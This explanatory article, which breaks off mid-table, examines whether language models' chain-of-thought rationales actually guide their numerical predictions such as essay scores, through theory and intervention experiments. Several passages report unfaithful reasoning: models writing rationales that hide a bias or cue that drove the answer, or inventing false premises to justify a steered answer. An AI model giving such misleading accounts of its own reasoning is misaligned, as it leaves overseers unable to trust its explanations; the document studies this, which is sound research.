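# Whether chain-of-thought rationales guide a language model's numerical predictions

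## What a rationale is and what it would mean for it to guide a prediction

A rationale, also called a chain of thought, is free text that a language model writes before its answer and presents as the reasons for that answer. People ask for rationales in mathematics and exam questions, and also when the answer is a rating, a probability or some other number. Suppose a model reads a student's essay in favour of a later start to the school day. It writes that the thesis is clear, that the second paragraph repeats the evidence of the first, and that several sentences run together. Then it gives the essay 3 out of 5. These comments may not be the reason for the 3, even though they come before it and a teacher would naturally read them that way.

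### How the score comes to depend on the text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. That token joins the input and the process repeats. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the outcome as a product of two factors. For an essay *x*, a rationale *r* and a score *s*:

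$$p(r, s \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(s \mid x, r)$$

The model samples a three-sentence rationale given the essay, and then a score given both the essay and the rationale. But the essay is still in the input when the model produces the score, and the formula allows the second factor to have the same value for every possible *r*. In that case, the score would depend only on the essay.

Placing text before a score may shift the score for reasons other than the text's content, because each extra token also gives the network another round of computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as dots, let models solve algorithmic problems they had previously failed. Guidance requires more than a shift in the score. It means that the prediction depends causally on the content of the rationale,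 so that a different rationale would have led to a different prediction.

### Three relations between text and number

In the essay example, the rationale may guide the score by carrying the information that fixes it. The weakness of the evidence then affects the score only when the model writes about it, and a rationale that praised the evidence would have led to a 4. Alternatively, the model may have settled on a judgement by the time it finished reading the essay and then written sentences to suit it, which makes the text a rationalisation. Or the essay may produce the score and the text separately, in which case the text contributes nothing to the score and can even contradict it.

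Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew similar diagrams for an instruction, a rationale and an answer, and used interventions to determine which diagram fit each model and task. With GPT-3.5 on school-level word problems, randomly changing the numbers in the rationale cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while changing the instruction had no significant effect, so the model was following its rationale. The pattern reversed on addition of long numbers, where corrupting the rationale made no significant difference but a misleading hint in the instruction cut accuracy from 78% to 23%. On several other tasks, the answer depended on both the rationale and the instruction. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which extends this analysis to models trained for long reasoning, also concludes that the usual behaviour is probably a mixture of reasoning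 and explaining.

Researchers have to look inside the network to distinguish rationalisation from a bare common cause. Bao and colleagues do not separate the two, and interventions on the text alone cannot do so, because changing the rationale leaves the answer the same in both cases. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activations at the last token before the rationale began, and measured how well it predicted the yes-or-no answer the model would give after the rationale. On judging whether social behaviour was acceptable, the probe ranked a future "yes" above a future "no" more than 99% of the time in all five models. On logical deduction, the figure ranged from 69% to 88%, and this was also the task where rationales tended to raise accuracy most.

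Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. Sometimes the model then invented a premise to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, as we would expect if it were rationalising. In other runs it stated true premises and gave an answer that did not follow from them, which suggests more that the text and the answer were produced separately. But the push acted on every token, including the answer, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the change passed through the text.

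Models also encode information about an essay's score before they write any rationale. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) probed 25 small models at the point where each would write its score, without first writing an assessment. On average, a model's best layer accounted for 77% of the variance in human scores on 30 essays for the longest of three writing tasks, and 43% for the shortest. The early judgement that rationalisation requires is therefore available to the models, but Huang and colleagues stress that the models may not use it. The probes also predicted human scores rather than the models' own.

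### Guidance, faithfulness and plausibility

A faithful rationale describes what produced the prediction. A plausible one convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that human raters can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness whose conclusions vary between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem.

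A language model can easily produce a plausible rationale that is not faithful. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) gave a large model student essays with scores assigned by human markers, and asked for a one-sentence reason for each score. For an essay on patience that scored 2 out of 6 for organisation, the model wrote that the essay jumped abruptly from a general remark to a single anecdote and lacked a clear conclusion. The comment is sensible, but it played no part in producing the score, which a human had already assigned. When the same model had to choose the scores itself, it agreed poorly with the markers, and an LLM judge (a language model that rates texts in place of people) also rated its reasons lower.

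Whether a rationale guides a prediction is also separate from whether it is faithful. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and tracked the probability of the final answer as the rationale grew. In some small models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the rationale never mentioned the cue, yet the probability of the cued option rose as the rationale went on. An unfaithful rationale seems to have guided the answer in these cases. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the rationale sometimes acknowledged the cue's influence, but the probability was high from the start and hardly changed, so the rationale was faithful but had little left to influence.

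How much the answer moved also depended on the kind of model. The final answer differed from the initial one in 65% of cases for imitation-trained models, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reinforcement-trained ones. At best, these figures suggest how much the rationale guided the answer. A model may work through alternatives and return to its first answer, and a rising probability does not show which part of the text, if any, caused the rise.

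A user who only wants more accurate scores needs the rationale to guide the prediction in the right direction, but a student appealing a mark needs the rationale to be faithful. A rationale that is only plausible helps neither of them, and may harm the student if it persuades them that the mark was sound.

### Reading a number out of a model

There are two ways to obtain the essay's score. A direct readout takes the score without a rationale, usually from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" to "5". A rationale-first readout takes the score after the model has written its rationale, so both the rationale and the score that follows it can vary by chance. Some methods sample several rationales and combine the resulting answers, which is called self-consistency.

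Either readout yields a distribution over scores. Suppose the scores from 1 to 5 have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 40%, 35% and 10%. The mode, the single most likely score, is 3. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, is 3.35. A weaker essay with probabilities of 15%, 30%, 45%, 10% and 0% has the same mode but a mean of 2.5, so only the mean separates the two essays. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mode and the mean for models that grade other models' answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the similar point that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the share of probability on "yes" ranks cases finely, while a sampled verdict keeps only one bit of that information.

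Sampling temperature controls how closely the sampled tokens follow these probabilities. At temperature 1, the model samples from them unchanged. A temperature of *T* in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At 0.5, the first essay's chance of a 3 rises from 40% to about 52%, and near zero the model always gives the mode.

Five measures recur in the evidence on whether such predictions are any good:

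- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers, such as model scores and human scores, follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Spearman correlation does the same for the rank order of the items and ignores the distances between them.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing; the percentages from Cox and colleagues above are AUC values.
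- The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, coded as 0 or 1, and lower is better.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two whole distributions lie, for instance a model's spread of scores and that of a group of human raters, with 0 for identical ones.

Correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence can give conflicting results. A model that marks every essay exactly one point too high has a perfect correlation with the human markers. Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so mistaking a 3 for a 4 counts as much as mistaking it for a 5.

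### From self-explaining classifiers to a dispute about explanation

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One of their systems chose a label and then explained it, and its labels were 84.0% accurate. Another wrote an explanation first, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 81.7%, but the explanation must have guided the label, because the second network never saw the sentences. Today's models can still use the question itself when they answer, so we can't be certain that their rationales guide their predictions.

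*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early systems learned from explanations people had written. With chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, a few worked examples or an instruction to think step by step were enough to make a large model write its reasoning before its answer, and accuracy on many problems rose.

Researchers soon questioned what the text revealed. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their rationales gave detailed arguments for the wrong option and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to the summary by Barez and colleagues.

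Barez and colleagues argue from findings of this kind that rationales are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". In a sample of 1,000 papers, they count 244 that treat rationales as a way to interpret a model. They suggest that the findings may result from the architecture, because a network computes along many parallel paths, while a rationale describes one step after another and can include only some of them. They also report the counterargument that a rationale can be useful to a doctor or a lawyer even if the model reached its answer in a different way.

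This position still needs to be tested for numerical predictions, since most of the evidence for it comes from multiple-choice questions and mathematics. It also concerns faithfulness more than guidance. Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one. A rationale that omits much of what led to a prediction could still change the predicted number.

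### Why ratings are a harder test than sums

In arithmetic, the text of the rationale determines the answer. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered one figure in a worked solution and let the model finish. The altered figure led to a specific wrong total, so a correct total showed that the model had departed from the text, and annotators could check whether it had acknowledged the error. The explanations for Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs nearly determine the label, since a classifier that saw only the explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

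No rule assigns a score of 3 to a rationale such as "the thesis is clear but the evidence repeats". The same words could precede a 2 or a 4 without contradiction, so a reader cannot find a mismatch by logic. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 rated a collection of flawed dialogues 5.34 on average when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The reasons were similar in both cases, which makes the difference in scores hard to explain from the reasons alone.

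A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the rationale guided the prediction. Do and colleagues trained a small model to write the score before the reason, so the reason could not have guided the score. The model's agreement with human markers (where 1 is perfect) still rose from 0.664 without rationales to 0.711, compared with only 0.682 when the reason came first. The effect of order may be different when a model is prompted without such training. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) found that scoring benefited when the model wrote its feedback first.

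Similar rationales can also accompany different scores. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the rationales of seven models with those of a human marker on 30 essays. For six of the seven models, the rationales were on average more similar to the human's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, though for one model that comparison rests on a single essay. Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite in their discussion, but their figures do not support it. The sample is small, and their similarity measure may miss a single word, such as "somewhat" or "seriously", that determines the score.

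## Theory: what averaging over sampled rationales computes

A model that marks the same essay twice may write two different rationales and give two different scores. Averaging the scores from many runs gives a number that varies less than a single score. Probability theory shows what this average estimates and how much of the error averaging can remove, whether or not the rationales are sound.

### The rationale as a hidden variable

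Someone who wants only the score can treat the rationale as a hidden variable, a quantity that changes from run to run and drops out once we sum over all its possible values. Theoretical papers usually write *z* for the rationale and *y* for the answer. The probability of a score is then its probability after each possible rationale, weighted by how often the model writes that rationale:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

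This sum is called marginalisation, and its result is the marginal distribution. Suppose 70% of a model's rationales for an essay are positive and lead to a score of 4 with probability 0.6, while the other 30% are negative and lead to a 4 with probability 0.1. The marginal probability of a 4 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) argues for modelling a rationale and then an answer given that rationale when the answer is harder to model directly. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses the same sum as a training target.

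A language model's marginal distribution over scores can differ from its direct readout. In probability theory, the chance of a 4 given the essay is the same number however we compute it. A language model need not satisfy this rule, because it processes a different input when a rationale comes between the essay and the score. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two probabilities for this reason. Averaging over more rationales therefore need not bring the score closer to the direct readout, and only experiments can show which is more accurate.

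### Self-consistency estimates the sum by sampling

Summing over every text a model might write is impossible, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling. They drew 40 outputs for each question and returned the most frequent answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single rationale written by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

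The vote also helped where a single rationale lowered accuracy. On the e-SNLI sentence pairs, PaLM-540B was 85.8% accurate without a rationale, 81.0% with one and 88.4% with a vote over the answers from 40. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method as a baseline.

The vote counts each sample equally, although the formula weights rationales by their probability. This is correct because the model already samples likely rationales more often, so weighting them again would count the probability twice. When Wang and colleagues weighted each sample by its full probability, accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%.

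The share of samples that give a certain answer is an unbiased estimate of that answer's marginal probability, so it is right on average over many repetitions. But it is unbiased for the model's own distribution, and the model may be wrong. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, *n* the number of samples, and *c* equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected squared gap between the estimated probability and *c* is

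$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - c)^2$$

The part divided by *n* is estimation error, and the rest is model error. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, five samples leave an estimation error of 0.048 and a model error of 0.36. A thousand samples would almost eliminate the estimation error, but the model error would still be 0.36.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models used as annotators. Averaging over repeated runs reduces run-to-run variation, and averaging over rewordings of the prompt reduces variation due to wording. The effect of choosing one model or one temperature remains unless the researcher varies that choice too.

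Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that sampling settings can change the model's own distribution. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so unusual rationales appeared less often than the raw probabilities imply, and some could not appear at all. Their vote therefore estimated the marginal distribution under those settings.

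### Votes suit right-or-wrong scoring and means suit squared error

Given a distribution over answers, we still have to choose one prediction. The minimum Bayes risk rule chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under that distribution, so the best choice depends on how we measure loss. If all wrong answers count as equally bad, the best choice is the most probable answer. Hariri and colleagues show that a self-consistency vote is exactly this rule, with the sampled answers used in place of the full distribution.

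For squared error, let μ be the mean of the distribution and *v* the number we report. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - v)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\mu - v)^2$$

The variance does not depend on *v*, so the loss is lowest when *v* equals the mean. For absolute error, the best choice is the median.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give the example of a product review for which a model assigns 30% to one star, 30% to three stars and 40% to five stars. The three rules then lead to three different predictions, and each does best on its own measure:

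| Prediction | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode: 5 | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Median: 3 | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean: 3.2 | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

An average can be a value, such as 3.2, that no single sample could have taken. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as a general advantage of working with numbers and other structured answers, because a method that must pick one of the sampled texts cannot return a compromise between them.

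Ordinary decoding ignores the distance between numbers, as *RELISH* (2026) observes, so it treats 2 as no closer to 3 than 5 is. *TRACT* (2025) applies the mean to judges that write a rationale before their score. Lukasik and colleagues found that the mean of 16 samples from PaLM-2 models had a slightly lower error than greedy decoding when rating how similar two sentences are. For the largest model, the mean reduced the typical error from 0.628 to 0.610 on a scale from 0 to 5. The benefit shrank as the models grew, in some cases because the larger models spread their probability less widely.

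These rules are optimal only under the distribution we put into them. If the model's distribution is wrong, its mean can be far from the human mean, and another prediction might happen to be closer.

### How a vote can amplify an error

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A majority vote over five samples is right only if at least three of them are right, which happens about 32% of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote more stable but less accurate in this case. With 25 samples it is right about 15% of the time, and this falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

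If we instead report the right answer's share of the samples as its probability, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives an expected squared error of 0.60 with one sample and 0.408 with five. Treating the winner of a vote among the same five samples as certain raises the error to 0.68, because it rounds a 40% share down to zero.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, shows that the right answer needs only a plurality, not a majority. If the wrong 60% were split evenly among five answers, each would have 12%, and the right answer would win with 40% if the vote were large enough. Voting is therefore safest when errors are spread across many answers. Wang and colleagues expected this in reasoning problems, on the grounds that incorrect reasoning is less likely than correct reasoning to arrive at the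 same answer. Voting offers less protection for ratings, because a scale from 1 to 5 has only four wrong answers, and a model that is too generous will keep choosing the same one.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call the vote a "mode amplifier" and prove that it approaches the model's most common answer exponentially fast, whether that answer is right or wrong. They drew nine samples for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer beat the right one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. On 6.6% of problems for each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote.

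Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on questions where more samples agreed, and they suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. But all the samples can agree on a wrong answer, and Li and Long argue that measuring how often this happens requires questions with known answers.

### Variance between rationales and within them

For ratings, the mean is usually the more useful prediction, and its error has a simple structure. Let *m(z)* be the mean score once the rationale *z* is fixed, and μ the marginal mean over all rationales. The distance of one sampled score from μ has two parts:

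$$y - \mu = \big(y - m(z)\big) + \big(m(z) - \mu\big)$$

When we square both sides and average, the cross term vanishes, because for any fixed rationale *y* − *m(z)* averages zero. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big(m(z)\big)$$

Here the expectation is the within-rationale variance, the spread of scores that remains after the text is fixed. The variance of *m(z)* is the between-rationale variance, which arises because the model can write different rationales. In arithmetic, the text usually determines the answer, so nearly all the variance is between rationales. Comments on an essay don't determine its score as tightly, so more of the variance is within rationales.

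Researchers also use this split outside essay scoring. *MMR1* (2025) applies it to whether an answer is correct, as part of a training method. *ODAR* (2026) applies it to a model's uncertainty and assumes that differences between reasoning paths outweigh differences in wording on rigorous reasoning tasks. That assumption is plausible for mathematics, but it would need to be tested for ratings.

Now suppose we sample *K* rationales and average their conditional means, reading each *m(z)* from the probabilities of the score tokens. Let *h* be the mean score from human markers. The average differs from *h* by a chance deviation from μ plus the fixed gap between μ and *h*. The chance deviation is zero on average, so the cross term vanishes again:

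$$\text{expected squared error} = (\mu - h)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(m(z)\big)}{K}$$

The gap μ − *h* is the model's bias on this essay. Averaging over five rationales removes 80% of the between-rationale variance, and averaging over ten removes 90%. Averaging does not reduce the bias, however many rationales are sampled.

If we sample *M* scores from each rationale instead of reading its conditional mean, the error also includes the within-rationale variance divided by *KM*. Taking a hundred scores from one rationale would therefore remove almost all the noise within that rationale but none of the noise between rationales.

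The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Under Mouzouni's correction for runs with a correlation of ρ between them, *K* runs are equivalent to only *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, five runs are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, and even an unlimited number is equivalent to no more than five. A model update during data collection or a system that processes requests in batches might cause such correlation. Using one model for all the rationales does not make them correlated in this sense, because the errors they share through that model are part of the bias.

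### An essay with two kinds of rationale

Suppose the essay in favour of a later start to the school day received a mean score of 3.0 from several human markers. Of the model's rationales, 70% are favourable, and the scores that follow them average 4.2. The other 30% are critical, and the scores that follow them average 2.2. Within each group, the scores have a variance of 0.16.

The marginal mean is 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 3.6, so the bias is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. The between-rationale variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (4.2 − 2.2)² = 0.84, and the total variance is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.00. With one rationale, the expected squared error of the conditional mean is 0.36 + 0.84 = 1.20. Averaging over five rationales reduces it to 0.36 + 0.84/5 = 0.528, and it approaches 0.36 as the number of rationales grows.

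Now let the model praise the essay 98% of the time and keep everything else the same. The marginal mean rises to 4.16 and the squared bias to about 1.35, while the between-rationale variance falls to about 0.08. Averaging has very little left to remove:

| Rationales averaged | Error when 70% praise the essay | Error when 98% praise the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.424 |
| 5 | 0.528 | 1.361 |
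| 20 | 0.402 | 1.350 |
| Unlimited | 0.360 | 1.346 |

The model that nearly always praises would also seem more dependable to someone who ran it several times, even though its averaged score is much further from the human mean. All five of its rationales would be favourable in about 90% of trials, compared with 17% for the other model.

Averaging may also fail to beat a direct readout. If the same model predicted 3.4 with no rationale, its squared error would be 0.16, lower than averaging any number of rationales could achieve in either column. The formula guarantees an improvement only over a single sampled rationale.

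### Averaged probabilities and the Brier score

A similar result holds for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and it holds for every single event. Suppose *K* rationales lead to the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, with an average of *q̄*, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Expanding the squares gives

$$(\bar q - o)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - o)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - \bar q)^2$$

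The left side is the Brier score of the averaged forecast. The right side is the average of the separate Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Variance is never negative, so the averaged forecast never scores worse than the separate forecasts do on average. This is an example of convexity. Squared error curves upwards, so the error at the average point is never greater than the average of the errors.

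Three forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30% for an event that then happens have Brier scores of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is lower by 0.06, the variance of the three forecasts. The 90% forecast scores better still, but nobody could have known beforehand which forecast would score best.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the gain from averaging forecasts equals their disagreement for a whole family of scoring rules. This family includes the ranked probability score, which suits ratings because it penalises a near miss less than a distant one. Right-or-wrong scoring is not convex in this way, so a vote can score worse than its members do on average.

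However, averaging can leave probabilities too close to the middle. Krüger also shows that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident when the forecasts disagree. The average can be underconfident even when they agree. If two rationales rely on independent pieces of evidence, and each piece alone would raise an even chance to 70%, together they would justify about 84%, but the average stays at 70%. How much averaging helps in real forecasting has to be measured.

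### Pooling keeps the spread and averaging discards it

Pooling several runs combines all their samples, or all their score distributions, into one distribution, while averaging reduces them to a single number. In the original essay example, the pool has a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 1.00, with clusters of scores around 4.2 and 2.2. Averaging keeps only the 3.6, a score that neither kind of rationale typically leads to.

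The average also varies less between repetitions as more sampled scores go into it. Its variance is 0.20 with five scores and 0.01 with a hundred. That small variance means we have estimated the model's mean precisely, but it doesn't measure how far the model's rationales agree about the essay, let alone how far the human markers agree with one another.

Economists face the same choice when they summarise surveys of professional forecasters. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) distinguishes the average of the forecasters' individual variances from the variance of their pooled distribution. The difference between the two is disagreement. In the essay example, the average variance is 0.16, the pooled variance is 1.00 and the disagreement is 0.84.

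Some methods, such as quantile averaging, return a whole distribution but still discard the disagreement between rationales. Quantile averaging averages the distributions' medians, their 90th percentiles, and so on. If the scores after praise and after criticism had distributions of the same shape, the result would be a single cluster around 3.6 with a variance of 0.16. Krüger finds that quantile averaging can be better calibrated than pooling, so the narrower result is not always a mistake. But a teacher couldn't tell from it that the model's rationales split into two groups.

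An averaged score also doesn't come from any single rationale. Hariri and colleagues treat choosing an answer and choosing a rationale to display as separate decisions. After a vote, a system can show a rationale that led to the winning answer. With averaging, a student might receive a score of 3.6 alongside one of the favourable rationales, which explains a score of about 4.2.

### Why a gain from averaging does not validate the reasons

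If the rationale has no effect on the score, *p(y | x, z)* is the same for every *z*, so we can take it outside the sum. The probabilities of the rationales add up to one, so the marginal distribution equals the distribution after any single rationale. Averaging the conditional means therefore gives the same value as any one of them.

In practice, though, people often average sampled scores, and averaging reduces the error even when the rationale is irrelevant. A second model could have the same marginal mean of 3.6 and the same total variance of 1.00, but with all of the variance within rationales. For both models, the expected squared error is 1.36 for a single run and 0.56 for the average of five runs. Both improve by the same amount, although the rationale shifts the mean score by two points in the first model and has no effect in the second.

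An experimenter can tell the two models apart by sampling several scores after each rationale, or by computing the mean score for each rationale from the token probabilities. If the means differ reliably between rationales for the same essay, the rationale text must be responsible, because it is the only input that changed. The effect might still come from the rationale's length or from one enthusiastic adjective in its opening line, rather than from its reasoning.

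Rationales can even create the noise that averaging then reduces. Suppose a model would give an essay 3.6 directly, but a random choice of tone at the start of each rationale moves the score up to 4.2 or down to 2.2, with the probabilities from the example. The rationales then add only variance. Averaging five of them cuts the error from 1.20 to 0.528, which is still higher than the direct readout's error of 0.36.

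Wang and colleagues reported that voting over sampled rationales improved accuracy even when the reasoning in the prompt was flawed. They replaced all the numbers in their worked examples except the final answers with random ones, so that one example derived 5 cars from 7 + 6. With these prompts, the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B on GSM8K was 14.9% with one rationale and 23.4% with a vote over 40. With correct examples, the vote reached 27.7%. The sampled rationales also contained mistakes. In one, PaLM-540B compared two slightly wrong population figures and correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States.

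## Experiments that cut or corrupt a model's own rationale

Averaging can improve a prediction even when the rationale has no effect on it, so researchers have to change the rationale to test whether it guides the prediction. They let a model answer a question, alter the rationale it wrote, put the altered text back into the input as if the model had written it, and ask for the answer again, keeping the question the same. They measure how often the answer changes over many questions.

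### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four alterations that later studies have reused. On the rationale for the school-day essay, they would work like this:

- Truncation keeps only the opening, such as the comment that the thesis is clear, and asks for the score straight away. If the model already gives its final score, the later comments did not change it.
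- Inserting a mistake replaces one sentence with a false one, such as a claim that every paragraph brings new evidence. The model then writes the rest of the rationale from that point and gives a score.
- Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the words, in case the model has encoded information in its phrasing that a reader would miss.
- Filler replaces the whole rationale with dots, which gives the network extra computation without any content.

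Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 rationales per question, about four sentences each, and cut every rationale after each sentence. The table gives their results for five of the eight sets, with the share of changed answers averaged over the places where they made the cut or inserted the mistake:

| Questions | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a rationale | Accuracy with one |
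|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The rationale could guide answers without improving them. Cutting the rationale short changed more answers on the logic questions than on any other set except algebra, yet writing a rationale raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point. On text completion, writing a rationale lowered accuracy by about five points.

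Paraphrasing a rationale hardly affected accuracy, so its benefit probably did not depend on information hidden in its wording. Filler did not raise accuracy on any set, though it did in the experiments on algorithmic problems that Barez and colleagues cite.

Lanham and colleagues also compared answers with and without a rationale across models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They then used addition problems, which they could make harder by including more numbers. The rationale changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This suggests that a model relies on its rationale mainly when it cannot do the task without one.

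### Direct and indirect effects

Altering the rationale shows whether the answer depends on it. In causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, researchers instead change the input and measure how much of the effect on the answer passes through the rationale.

Suppose the prompt includes a note that another teacher gave the essay a 5. The note might raise the model's score directly, or it might lead the model to write a more favourable rationale, which then raises the score. Let *x* be the input without the note and *r* the rationale that the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the input with the note and *r*ₕ the rationale that follows. If *m* is the mean score after a given input and rationale, the two effects are

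$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x_h, r) - m(x, r)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x, r_h) - m(x, r)\big]$$

The direct effect adds the note but keeps the old rationale. The indirect effect leaves the note out but uses the rationale that the model wrote after seeing it. With invented scores, the four combinations might be:

| | Rationale written without the note | Rationale written with the note |
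|---|---|---|
| Note absent | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Note present | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The total effect is 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8, the direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.7 because the note raises the score more when a favourable rationale follows it. We therefore can't always divide a total effect into a direct and an indirect share.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of the method and covered twelve models. The team used GPT-4 to alter questions, for example by asking whether Poseidon resembles Neptune rather than whether he resembles Vulcan, and measured each effect as a loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, ChatGPT lost 56 points when it received the rationale for the altered problem (the indirect effect), but only 1 point when the problem changed and the rationale did not. GPT-4 lost 21 points in the first case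 and 30 in the second. It often treated the altered steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the indirect effect was larger for GPT-4, at 40 points, than for ChatGPT, at 15.

### Harder questions and the influence of the text

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether difficulty determines how much a rationale constrains the answer. They ran the experiment mainly on Gemma-2-9B and repeated it on Llama-3.1-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Of 11,390 questions, they kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps.

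They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation, so that "5 + 3 = 8" might become "5 + 7 = 12". On the other two sets, they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that option B was correct. The model could then ignore the altered step (bypass), notice the error and fix it (self-correction), or finish with a wrong answer (error propagation). The table shows how often errors propagated, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets:

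| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
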